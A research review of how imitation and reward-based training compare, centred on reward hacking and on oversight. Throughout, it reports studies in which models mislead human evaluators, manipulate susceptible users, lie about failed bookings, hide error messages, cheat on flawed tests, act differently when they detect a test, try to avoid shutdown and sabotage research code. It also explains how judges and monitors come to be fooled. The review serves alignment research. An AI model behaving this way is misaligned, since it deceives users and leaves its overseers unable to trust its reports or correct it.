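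Another version was given only five worked examples. It generated 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those a program selected for having the right final answer, and repeated the process. Training on solutions selected this way is a form of reward optimization.

The two models did almost equally well on final answers. When each model's most common answer among 96 attempts was counted, the imitating model was wrong on 22.3% of test problems and the rewarded one on 23.5%. The rewards required much less supervision, since each problem needed only a number instead of a full solution.

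Human annotators checked the reasoning in solutions that had reached the right answer, and found a mistaken step in 11.4% of the imitating model's and 19.8% of the rewarded model's. One problem asked how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days. The rewarded model correctly answered 12, but wrote along the way that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". The program did not check the steps, so training did nothing to discourage faulty reasoning that still led to the right answer. Annotators often disagreed about what counted as a mistake, so the exact rates are uncertain.

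Uesato and colleagues could reduce these mistakes by replacing the program with a reward model. They trained one kind on human judgments of each step and another only on whether the final answer was right. Surprisingly, the second kind agreed with the human judgments of steps 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Recognizing a bad step is probably easier for a model than working out the answer internally. When this reward model selected the training solutions, the share with flawed reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. (Both figures are for answers that a reward model also picked at test time.)

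Uesato and colleagues expect this benefit to be smaller outside mathematics. A wrong step in a calculation usually leads to a wrong answer, but manipulating users may raise their reported satisfaction.

Training on rewards without demonstrations also requires a model that sometimes succeeds, which *SERA* (2026) lists as a drawback of reinforcement learning for coding agents. Its team chose supervised training instead, also citing unstable training runs and complicated infrastructure, but acknowledges that reinforcement learning may be the only way to make progress with the very best models. Verma had the same difficulty with a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. After several attempts to stop training from collapsing, Verma got stable runs, but the model didn't learn. Verma then turned to on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model corrects the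 attempts of the model being trained.

### When picking the best answer was enough

Best-of-$n$ is another way to apply a reward model to an imitating policy. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) compared it with reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-3 to research questions with a text-based web browser and write answers with references. The model first imitated about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the browser. They trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons between answers.

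People preferred the reinforcement learning model's answers to the imitating model's 58% of the time. They preferred the best of 64 answers from the imitating model to a single answer from it 68% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, these are leads of 0.32 and 0.75 points. Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-64 selection added little to best-of-64 selection alone.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more websites, and the reward model can then judge what it found. The reward model had also learned mostly from outputs of the imitating model and best-of-$n$, so it may have been less reliable on outputs from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's outputs less varied, which leaves best-of-$n$ with less to choose from.

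Best-of-64 won 56% of comparisons against the people who had supplied the demonstrations. A model that only imitated them would not normally exceed 50%, though it might if it were more consistent than they were.

If the imitating model isn't carefully tuned, the comparison can make reinforcement learning look better than it is. Nakano and colleagues adjusted how long their imitating model trained and how randomly it chose words, and this alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between imitation and reinforcement learning. To guard against this problem, Wu and colleagues tested their imitating models at three levels of randomness on the final books and reported the best result, which may slightly favor imitation.

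Doubling the number of demonstrations also raised the imitating model's score by about 0.13 points, as measured by a separate reward model. If that trend continued, imitation would need five or six times as many demonstrations to match reinforcement learning, and more than 50 times as many to match best-of-64.

Uesato and colleagues' results show what reinforcement learning adds when selection is available. These are the shares of wrong final answers, first when the model gives its single most likely solution, and then when a reward model's scores decide a weighted vote among 96:

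| Training | One solution | Weighted vote among 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 41.1% | 14.1% |
| Then rewards for the final answer | 35.0% | 14.2% |
| Then a reward model trained on final answers | 31.2% | 12.7% |
| Then a reward model trained on steps | 34.4% | 12.9% |

Reinforcement learning reduced the error of single solutions by up to ten percentage points, but reduced the error of the vote by at most 1.4 points. Selecting from the imitating model's solutions gave most of the same benefit. The remaining advantage of reinforcement learning is that the model needs to generate only one solution, which helps users who can't wait for 96.

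Stiennon and colleagues similarly found that labelers rated summaries from best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning about equally when the two sets had the same average reward.

### Failures that appear after reinforcement learning

A higher average score can hide new problems. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models in two stages to respond harmlessly to hostile prompts. Both stages used nearly the same overseer, a language model working from short written principles. In the imitation stage, a model criticized and revised its own harmful responses, and a fresh model learned to produce the revisions. In the reinforcement stage, a model chose the less harmful of two responses, and a reward model learned from those choices and from human comparisons of helpfulness.

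Crowdworkers who talked with the 52-billion-parameter models found the rewarded one, which had also trained on almost a million additional prompts, significantly less harmful than the imitating one. But with too much training, the rewarded models became harsh toward users or added stock reassurances to most of their responses to hostile prompts. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one firmly rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." These reassurances are harmless, so the principles gave the overseer little reason to mark them down.

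In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many failures reinforcement learning creates. They gave models with 2 to 32 billion parameters an image and a question, and the models had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. They first trained models of each size to imitate a much larger model's answers, then trained them on rewards. Another large model, not used in this training, judged the results.

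The reward hacking rate is the share of the rewarded model's answers that the judge classified as hacking, such as needless refusals and generic replies:

$$\mathrm{RHR} = \Pr\big[y_{\mathrm{RL}} \text{ is hacking}\big].$$

The newly rewarded failure rate counts only questions on which the rewarded model's answer $y_{\mathrm{RL}}$ earns a higher proxy reward $r$ than the imitating model's answer $y_{\mathrm{SFT}}$:

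$$\mathrm{NRFR} = \Pr\big[y_{\mathrm{RL}} \text{ is hacking} \;\big|\; r(y_{\mathrm{RL}}) > r(y_{\mathrm{SFT}})\big].$$

Suppose the rewarded model fails on 40 of 100 questions. It gets a higher proxy reward than the imitating model on 50 questions, and it fails on 25 of those. Its failure rate is then 40% across all questions and 50% on the questions where its reward is higher. The proxy reward therefore rose more often on failures (25 of 40) than on good answers (25 of 60).

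In several experiments, Yao and colleagues found that the second rate was higher than the first, and concluded that reinforcement learning creates failures. The rates show that the proxy reward favored bad answers, but not that reinforcement learning created the failures, because neither rate depends on whether the imitating model had failed too. In the example, both rates would be the same even if the imitating model had failed on the same 40 questions.

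The judge also scored both models' answers to each question from 0 to 10, and these scores support the conclusion better. One reward checked only whether the model refused or answered, with small adjustments for length and repetition. Training on it lowered the average score by 0.98 points for the smallest model and 0.64 for the largest. Even the largest model's answers got worse on 54.9% of questions. In this case, developers would have done better to stop after imitation.

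The reward's definition helps explain the damage. Refusing a risky request earned 3 points and answering it lost 3, while answering a harmless request earned 1.5 and refusing it lost 1.5. If $p$ is the probability that a request is risky, refusing is the better bet when

$$3p - 1.5(1-p) > -3p + 1.5(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > \tfrac13.$$

About 36% of the training requests were risky, so a model that couldn't tell risky requests from harmless ones would score highest by refusing everything. The reward also deducted 0.01 points per word and didn't depend on whether the answer was right. A careful 100-word answer to a harmless question lost one point for length and scored lower than a few empty words.

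A second reward added credit for words that also appeared in a reference answer. This raised the average score at every model size, by between 0.01 and 0.48 points, although between 26% and 42% of the answers still got worse. For the smallest model, the hacking rate fell from 42.6% to 25.5%. Adding credit for naming objects in the image raised the rate again, to 27.7%, since a model can name an object without using the image to answer the question.

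### Who decided which policy was better?

The table collects the main results. For studies with several model sizes or methods, it shows the comparison most informative about imitation and rewards.

| Study | Imitation copied | Rewards came from | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit users | Labelers' comparisons | Labelers | Preferred to the originals: imitation 43%, rewards 61% with a tenth of the parameters |
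| Wu and colleagues, passages | Labelers | Labelers' comparisons | Labelers | 10,000 demonstrations plus 10,000 comparisons beat 20,000 demonstrations |
| Nakano and colleagues | People using a browser | Labelers' comparisons | Labelers | Preferred to imitation: reinforcement learning 58%, best-of-64 68% |
| Uesato and colleagues | Written solutions | A program checking final answers | The program, and annotators for the steps | Wrong answers: 22.3% and 23.5%. Flawed reasoning: 11.4% and 19.8% |
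| Bai and colleagues | A model's revisions | A model's comparisons, plus people's for helpfulness | Crowdworkers | Rewarded model less harmful |
| Pan and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.6-Plus with checklists | Gemini 3.1 Pro with checklists | Imitation 45.5%, rewards 51.0% on equal numbers of tasks |
| Tao and colleagues | A stronger model | Running the tests | Running the tests | Imitation 39.6%, rewards 62.2% |
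| Yao and colleagues, 32 billion parameters | A larger model | A rule about refusals | Another large model | Rewarded model's answers worse on 54.9% of questions |

Training with rewards beat imitation most clearly on Wu and colleagues' book passages and Pan and colleagues' office tasks, where the researchers matched the number of labels or tasks across the two methods. In both cases the reward was close to what the judge wanted. When the reward left out something important, such as the reasoning in mathematics or the content of answers about images, imitation did better on that quality.

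A win is harder to interpret when the reward and the judge match closely, though, because a model trained on the reward can score well by learning mistakes that the two share. The human judges of the summaries and the web answers used much the same criteria as the people who trained the reward models. Pan and colleagues used a model from a different company as their judge, but it also worked from checklists. By contrast, Yao and colleagues' judge saw a reference answer for each question, and it may have favored imitation if the model that wrote the demonstrations also wrote those answers.

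Bai and colleagues changed the crowdworkers' instructions between training and testing. In earlier work, crowdworkers had picked the more harmless of two responses and often chose evasive ones. A model that Bai and colleagues trained on those comparisons learned to give canned refusals on sensitive topics. For the new tests, the researchers asked crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful response over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Under these instructions, the model's harmlessness rating fell in the later stages of training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. Crowdworkers following the old instructions would probably have missed the decline, since they had rewarded the same evasiveness.

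## Do models trained on approval learn to mislead the people who judge them?

When a policy exploits a small reward model, people can usually see that something has gone wrong. For example, Gao and colleagues' proxy gave a high score to a sentence about a tornado as the answer to a riddle, which no person would accept. The exploitation is harder to catch if the outputs also fool the people who check them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect by having people judge models' answers before and after RLHF.

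### More approval, hardly any more correct answers

The "before" models had learned only by imitation, so the experiment again compares the two kinds of training. One model, with 7 billion parameters, answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another model of the same size wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Both tasks have known solutions, so Wen and colleagues could measure the true reward. The coding benchmark had about 34 tests per problem, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

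For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they watched how people check programs. People mostly wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed the benchmark's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward agreed with a person's verdict almost as well as a second person did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63.

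Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which model had produced each output.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
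| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. The last column covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase can't come from a different mix of problems.

Suppose a model writes correct programs half the time, and evaluators approve 80% of those. If the share of incorrect programs they approve rises from 29.6% to 47.9%, total approval rises from about 55% to 64%, even though the model writes no more correct programs. A developer who saw only the approval figures would think the model had improved.

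The evaluators had not become careless, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the rewarded model and wrote slightly more tests. Their comments suggest that the rewarded model's errors were harder to detect. When the imitating model defended a wrong answer, it often contradicted itself or cited something irrelevant, whereas the rewarded model argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The rewarded model's wrong programs were also harder to read and often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. In one case, an evaluator's tests exposed errors in the imitating model's program, which passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but not in the rewarded model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

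Although the policy had trained only against proxy rewards, it could still mislead the human evaluators because they overlooked the same mistakes as the proxies. The models that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain the effect.

A detection method also failed on Wen and colleagues' model, where it did little better than guessing. The method used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

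### How weak were the judges?

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The evaluators had three minutes. Even before RLHF, they gave the wrong verdict on more than 40% of the questions, when random guessing would give 50%. After RLHF with the first reward, they were wrong more than half the time.

These overseers could therefore hardly check the answers and were unusually easy to sway with arguments. People without a time limit had established the correct answers. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so we can't tell from their results how much oversight would have been enough. The reward for programs was also very easy to earn without solving the problem, although it resembled how the students worked.

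The training is in dispute too. In 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and argued that bugs made the setup unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. They accepted that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubted that these experiments show how strongly models respond to it under ordinary RLHF. So the size of the increases in the table is uncertain.

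### Singling out the users who can be swayed

Carroll had earlier helped lead a study of a different kind of judge, the users of a chatbot. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cost developers nothing and show what users like. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on such ratings, with language models playing the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model again on the new ratings.

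In one setting, users wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as drug use. In another, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the users couldn't see the error. Other users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, or raised political questions.

The policy had already been through safety training and at first behaved well almost everywhere. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had gone through, leaving out the risks of harmful choices and agreeing with extreme political views. Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters changed in similar ways.

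Williams and colleagues then changed the first setting so that only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. The policy learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice, even when the users who rewarded it were only 2% of the total. Their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, but the result was the same without such explicit hints.

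A small calculation shows why being outnumbered 49 to 1 is so little protection. Suppose the 2% give +1 for encouragement and −1 for honest advice, while everyone else does the opposite. The average ratings are then:

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | −0.96 |
| Advises everyone honestly | +0.96 |
| Encourages only the 2% | +1.00 |

A policy that can't tell users apart does best by being honest. If it can identify the 2% who rate encouragement above honest advice, targeting them raises its average score by only 0.04 points. But in a conversation with one of those users, encouragement scores two points more than honest advice, just as it would if every user were like that. The policy learns more slowly because such conversations are rarer, but training on the other conversations need not counteract what it learns.

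In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a rewarded phrase had to appear in the policy's own output. Here, part of the trigger is in the input, so the policy doesn't have to discover it by chance. Hired judges are less exposed to this kind of targeting because the policy usually has no information about the particular person who will score its answer, so it can exploit only the mistakes that such judges tend to share.

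Attempts to prevent the behavior had mixed results. Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the total, but this did little to reduce the harm. They also used GPT-4o mini to remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the policy stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of traveling, for example by bringing up the weather at their destination. The filter was less likely to remove these conversations.

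Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, often showed no change after training, and a test for toxic language showed none. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from the starting model's. Adding safety data improved some of the scores, but the harmful encouragement continued. General tests rarely include the kind of user to whom the model responds badly.

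Williams and colleagues also let one trained policy reason privately before answering, which it had not done in training. In that reasoning, it nearly always justified encouraging a harmful act as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. Williams and colleagues don't claim to know whether this shows an intent to manipulate people, because a model's written reasoning can differ from whatever produces its answer.

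No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues decided which simulated users would reward harm. They acknowledge that the setting in which the chatbot gave advice about harmful choices was unrealistic, because those users enjoyed the outcome and then rated the chatbot more highly. The experiments are good evidence that a policy can find susceptible users if they exist. They don't show how many real users would reward such answers, or how harmful the answers would have to be before those users objected.

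### A flattering update to ChatGPT

Real users' ratings played a part in an incident in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. GPT-4o was then a model used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later because of the sycophancy. The model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

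OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gave a similar explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

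A small change in the weights can be enough to reverse what training reinforces. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a candid one on the main signal but 1.5 points higher on users' ratings. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, flattery earns the higher total reward when

$$1.5\,w > 1-w, \quad\text{or}\quad w > 0.4.$$

Training makes the flattering answer less likely at a weight of 0.35 but more likely at 0.45, even though neither signal's scores for the answers change.

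OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. The user trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also one of the signals used to train the update. If users overrate flattery, flattery would have improved the model's results in the trial.

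The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and has not isolated the effect of the ratings. The incident is still the clearest case outside the laboratory of a developer giving users' approval more influence and getting a sycophantic model.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

The people in the booking experiment could not see the failed booking, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators did not have time to read the whole passage. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies judges who see only part of what a policy does and fill in the rest from their own beliefs. The paper proves that RLHF can then fail in two ways.

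Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true value of what policy $\pi$ does, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the average value that the judge infers from what is visible. Let $E^+(\pi)$ be the average amount by which the judge overestimates the value, counting any other case as zero, and $E^-(\pi)$ the average amount by which the judge underestimates it. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi).$$

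If the same events always look the same to the judge, RLHF with unlimited comparisons finds a policy that maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$. Suppose this policy looks better to the judge than the truly best policy but is actually worse. Its $J_{\text{obs}}$ is then higher and its $J$ is lower, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be higher. This means the judge overestimates it more than the best policy or underestimates it less.

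Lang and colleagues use "deceptive inflation" for cases where a policy looks better and the judge overestimates it more, and "overjustification" for cases where a policy is worse and the judge underestimates it less. An overjustifying policy gives up some real value to show that it is doing well, like a student who spends a whole meeting with an adviser recounting last week's work instead of discussing what to do next.

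One of their examples shows both. An agent installs a driver and can then try to install a second program. Installing only the driver earns 1 point, and installing both earns 11. If the second installation fails, the total is −4, or −5 if the agent also hides the error message. The judge sees only a log. If the log shows only the driver installation, the agent may have stopped there or hidden a failed second installation.

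Suppose the second installation works half the time, and the judge thinks a log mentioning only the driver has a 50% chance of concealing a failure. The judge then values such a log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5. If the agent hides errors, half of its attempts visibly succeed and the rest produce this log, so hiding errors appears to be worth $0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 4.5$ on average. The table also gives the values when the installation works only 10% of the time and the judge puts the chance of a concealed failure at 90%.

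| What the agent does | True value (50% success) | Apparent value | True value (10% success) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Continues, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Continues, errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the 50% case, the agent should continue and leave errors visible, but RLHF selects the policy that hides them. This is deceptive inflation, since the judge overestimates that policy by 1.5 points. In the 10% case, the agent should stop after installing the driver. But a suspicious judge would take the short log as a sign of a hidden failure, so RLHF produces overjustification by selecting the policy that openly attempts an installation that will probably fail.

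An agent no longer benefits from hiding errors once the judge's suspicion exceeds five sixths, because the judge then rates a short log below an open failure. But a judge that suspicious also penalizes an agent that had good reason to stop, so more suspicion isn't always better.

Like the worthless answer in the earlier example, this requires no intent to deceive. A policy that copied a competent technician would leave errors visible if the technician did, because the imitation loss does not depend on what a judge can see. Lang and colleagues extend their result to DPO, so DPO does not offer the same protection.

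They also gave the learning algorithm a correct description of the judge's beliefs. In three of four small tests, it then found the truly best policy. In the fourth, the 50% case, it still learned to hide errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden a failure, so the algorithm could not learn separate values for the two cases from the judge's choices.

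### What else does a policy learn from exploiting its reward?

Learning to exploit one overseer may also change how a policy behaves elsewhere. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behavior learned in one of their settings consistently appeared in variations of that setting, and often in quite different ones.

Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of spread in *School of Reward Hacks*, using only imitation. They trained models to copy more than a thousand example outputs that exploited flawed grading of small tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The models then exploited flaws in new tasks and preferred graders who knew less. The examples were harmless, but GPT-4.1, the most capable of the models, also gave users dangerous advice and tried to avoid being shut down.

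An imitating policy can therefore learn exploits without receiving a reward, if its demonstrations contain them. Taylor and colleagues included exploits deliberately, but they can also be included by accident. Many developers now use other models' outputs as demonstrations, as Pan and colleagues did with Claude's office documents, and those models have usually been trained with reinforcement learning. If one of them learned to impress its overseer without doing the task, a new model can learn to do the same by copying it. So a model trained to please a reviewer who never invents a source may be an unsafe demonstrator, even though the reviewer would be a safe one.

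In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to exploit coding tasks, then used rewards to train it on tasks from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to exploit the tasks. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' goals, and attempt to sabotage research code. Conventional safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in conversations, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent. In Williams and colleagues' study, safety data had also improved test scores without removing the problem behavior.

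These results are evidence of what can happen once a model has learned to exploit its reward, but not of how often ordinary training teaches a model to do so. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the model information about exploits and chose tasks in which they worked. Taylor and colleagues trained only on examples of exploits. In both cases, the exploits were blatant enough for a model to recognize them as cheating, which may affect what it learns from them. A model that gradually becomes more flattering may not generalize in the same way.

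### How often do current models exploit flawed tests?

Developers now measure reward hacking before they release a model, often with tasks that have no honest solution or offer an obvious way to cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives reward hacking rates for that model and the older Opus 4.6. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) gives results for two newer Claude models on a task designed to elicit reward hacking. Both also report what happened when testers added a line to the prompt.

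| Test | Model | Cheated | Added line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | Discourages hacking | 37.5% |
| | Mythos Preview | 37.5% | | 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | Discourages hacking | 31.6% |
| | Mythos Preview | 13.3% | | 3.8% |
| A tempting task | Fable 5.1 | 57% | Mentions a test of behavior | 53% |
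| | Fable 5.2 | 34% | | 7% |

Newer models cheated less within each test. On a wider set of tempting tasks, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average and Opus 5.5 about 30%. These rates don't apply to everyday use, since most tasks have an honest solution and don't tempt models to cheat. They also don't show how much of the cheating comes from reward optimization, because nobody has published results from the same tests for versions of these models trained only by imitation.

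The last row shows that Fable 5.2 cheated about a fifth as often when the prompt mentioned a test, so a low cheating rate may partly reflect a model that recognizes tests. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic's audit of the related model Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. Anthropic gave little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on a model reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded, and warns that not observing failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

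peralice did the tests in a couple of days and calls the findings very tentative. On a coding task that was not designed as a trap but had a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 cheated too. In the tempting tasks, the automatic graders had marked some of its solutions as cheating, and peralice at first assumed that the graders were wrong, because the model's explanations seemed so honest. A closer look at the code showed that the explanations gave slightly different numbers from the ones the solutions actually used, which concealed what the solutions were doing.

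## Does a stronger overseer keep up with the policy it judges?

If the judge never changes, the policy has plenty of time to learn what the judge overlooks. Amplification addresses this by having copies of the policy advise the judge, so that the two improve together. Christiano thinks this works only if the judge is informed enough, efficient enough and independent enough of the model it is judging.

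### What the judge has to know

Christiano calls the first condition informed oversight: the overseer can work out everything the policy knows about how good a proposed output is. Being smarter than the policy doesn't guarantee this. Arbital's *Informed oversight* treats it as a problem of estimation. An overseer $B$ cares about the true value $U(y)$ of an output $y$, and gives the policy $A$ a reward $B(y)$. The reward is safe for the policy to maximize if the policy can't predict the overseer's errors. One way to write this is

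$$\mathbb{E}_A\left[U(y) - B(y)\right] = 0 \quad\text{for every } y,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_A$ is an average based on everything $A$ knows. The output that $A$ expects to earn the most is then also the one that $A$ expects to be best.

Christiano's example is a model that has to paint an original picture. Suppose an original is worth 7 points and a copy of an obscure painting is worth 2. The overseer doesn't recognize the copy and gives it 8. A model that knows it is copying can predict this 6-point error, even if the overseer is a far better critic. If the model looked up the painting while working, the overseer could check a record of what the model looked at. If the model memorized the painting during training, the overseer needs some way to detect the memorized painting in the model's weights.

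Informed oversight covers only errors that the policy could predict. Wei Dai's earlier objection still applies, because training can reinforce an output that happens to fool the judge even if the policy didn't anticipate that it would.

### What the judge may cost

An overseer that consults many copies of the policy takes more compute to run than the policy does. If one judgment takes $c$ times as much compute as one output, and the overseer judges a fraction $f$ of the outputs, judging takes $fc$ times as much compute as producing the outputs. Christiano limits an overseer that uses ten times as much compute as the policy to judging fewer than one output in ten, which keeps $fc$ below 1.

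Christiano would be happy with an overseer that costs 1,000 times as much to run as the policy and judges one in 10,000 of the policy's outputs. This adds 10% to the cost of running the policy, and Christiano allows another 10% for learning the reward and making the policy reliable in unfamiliar situations.

The policy then has to learn from the other 9,999 outputs without the overseer's verdict. Christiano hopes algorithms can learn to do this from a few scored examples. The usual alternative is to score the outputs with a reward model, which the policy can exploit. However good the overseer is, it prevents this only to the extent that its few verdicts correct the reward model.

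### When the judge takes advice from the policy

The simplest way to run amplification uses a single model that both trains on the overseer's rewards and advises the overseer. Christiano warns that this system can settle into a state where the model manipulates the reward and the manipulated reward favors manipulation.

Suppose a manipulative answer scores 1 when the adviser is manipulative too and 0 when the adviser is honest, while an honest answer always scores 0.6. If the model is manipulative a fraction $q$ of the time, manipulation scores $q$ on average. Training makes the model more honest if $q$ starts below 0.6, but if $q$ starts above 0.6, the model becomes more manipulative until $q$ reaches 1. The average score is then 1, higher than the 0.6 an honest model would get, so a developer who judged by the score would think training had succeeded.

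Christiano suggests two remedies. The overseer can sometimes judge without the model's help, or it can sometimes consult an older copy of the model. Developers also use older copies to stabilize self-play training. In the example, if an honest older copy advises on a fraction $s$ of the judgments, manipulation can score at most $1-s$, so using the older copy more than 40% of the time removes the bad outcome. Either remedy is more complicated than using one model.

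The calculation assumes that the older copy detects manipulation, but an older copy usually has less knowledge than the current policy, so consulting it makes the judge less informed as well as more independent.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes an experiment close to this case. A 4-billion-parameter model answered grade-school math problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and was then trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

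Zhou also showed the new wrong answers to the judge from before training, in effect an older copy. On a smaller set of problems, it accepted 89% of them, compared with 65% of the original wrong answers. The answers had become more convincing, and using an older copy as the judge would not have prevented this. Unrelated models also accepted a larger share of wrong answers, with a Llama model's rate rising from 48% to 57% and a Gemma model's from 76% to 92%.

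Most of the answers were wrong because Zhou had stopped the policy from reasoning before it answered. When the policy could reason, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 to 13 percentage points.

The same model became a much better judge when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. It then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers instead of 71.9%. If the judge solves a problem independently and accepts only a matching answer, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. If $a$ is its accuracy on these problems, then

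$$\Pr[\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}] \le 1 - a.$$

Here the limit was about 7%. When Zhou used these verdicts as the reward, the judge kept rejecting wrong answers throughout training. But a judge that can solve only 30% of the problems has a limit of 70%, so the method guarantees little on problems too hard for the judge.

### Spending more on every new answer

Saunders's idea is to put more effort into judging each new answer. As Saunders told Wei Dai, this assumes that for every answer that could fool the judge, there is some finite amount of computation beyond which any version of the judge rejects it.

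The assumption doesn't specify how fast the computation must grow. Suppose the judge's chance of accepting a flawed answer on the $t$-th sample is $1/t$. It then makes about 14 such mistakes on average in the first million samples, and the expected total grows without limit. If the chance is $1/t^2$, the expected total stays below two, however long training lasts.

How much computation this takes depends on how quickly extra computation reduces the chance of a mistake. If doubling the computation halves that chance, the millionth judgment needs a trillion times as much computation as the first, which is hopelessly impractical. If each additional unit of computation halves the chance, the millionth judgment needs only about 40 more units than the first, which is manageable.

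The assumption also fails for some flaws. An overseer with no information about where the copied painting came from can't discover that it was copied, however long it thinks.

### How much does a larger judge help?

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured what a judge's size contributes without any assistance. Small policies trained on grade-school math problems, with rewards from fixed judges that did not see the correct answers. At the start, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers. These are the results for a policy with half a billion parameters:

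| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Accepted in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% |

Within a family, the larger judge was harder to fool. The largest Qwen judge took almost three times as long as the next largest to lose 30% of its ability to reject wrong answers. But even this judge, with about 15 times as many parameters as the policy, ended up accepting almost half of the wrong answers. Across families, size alone was a poor predictor of how hard a judge was to fool, as the last three rows show.

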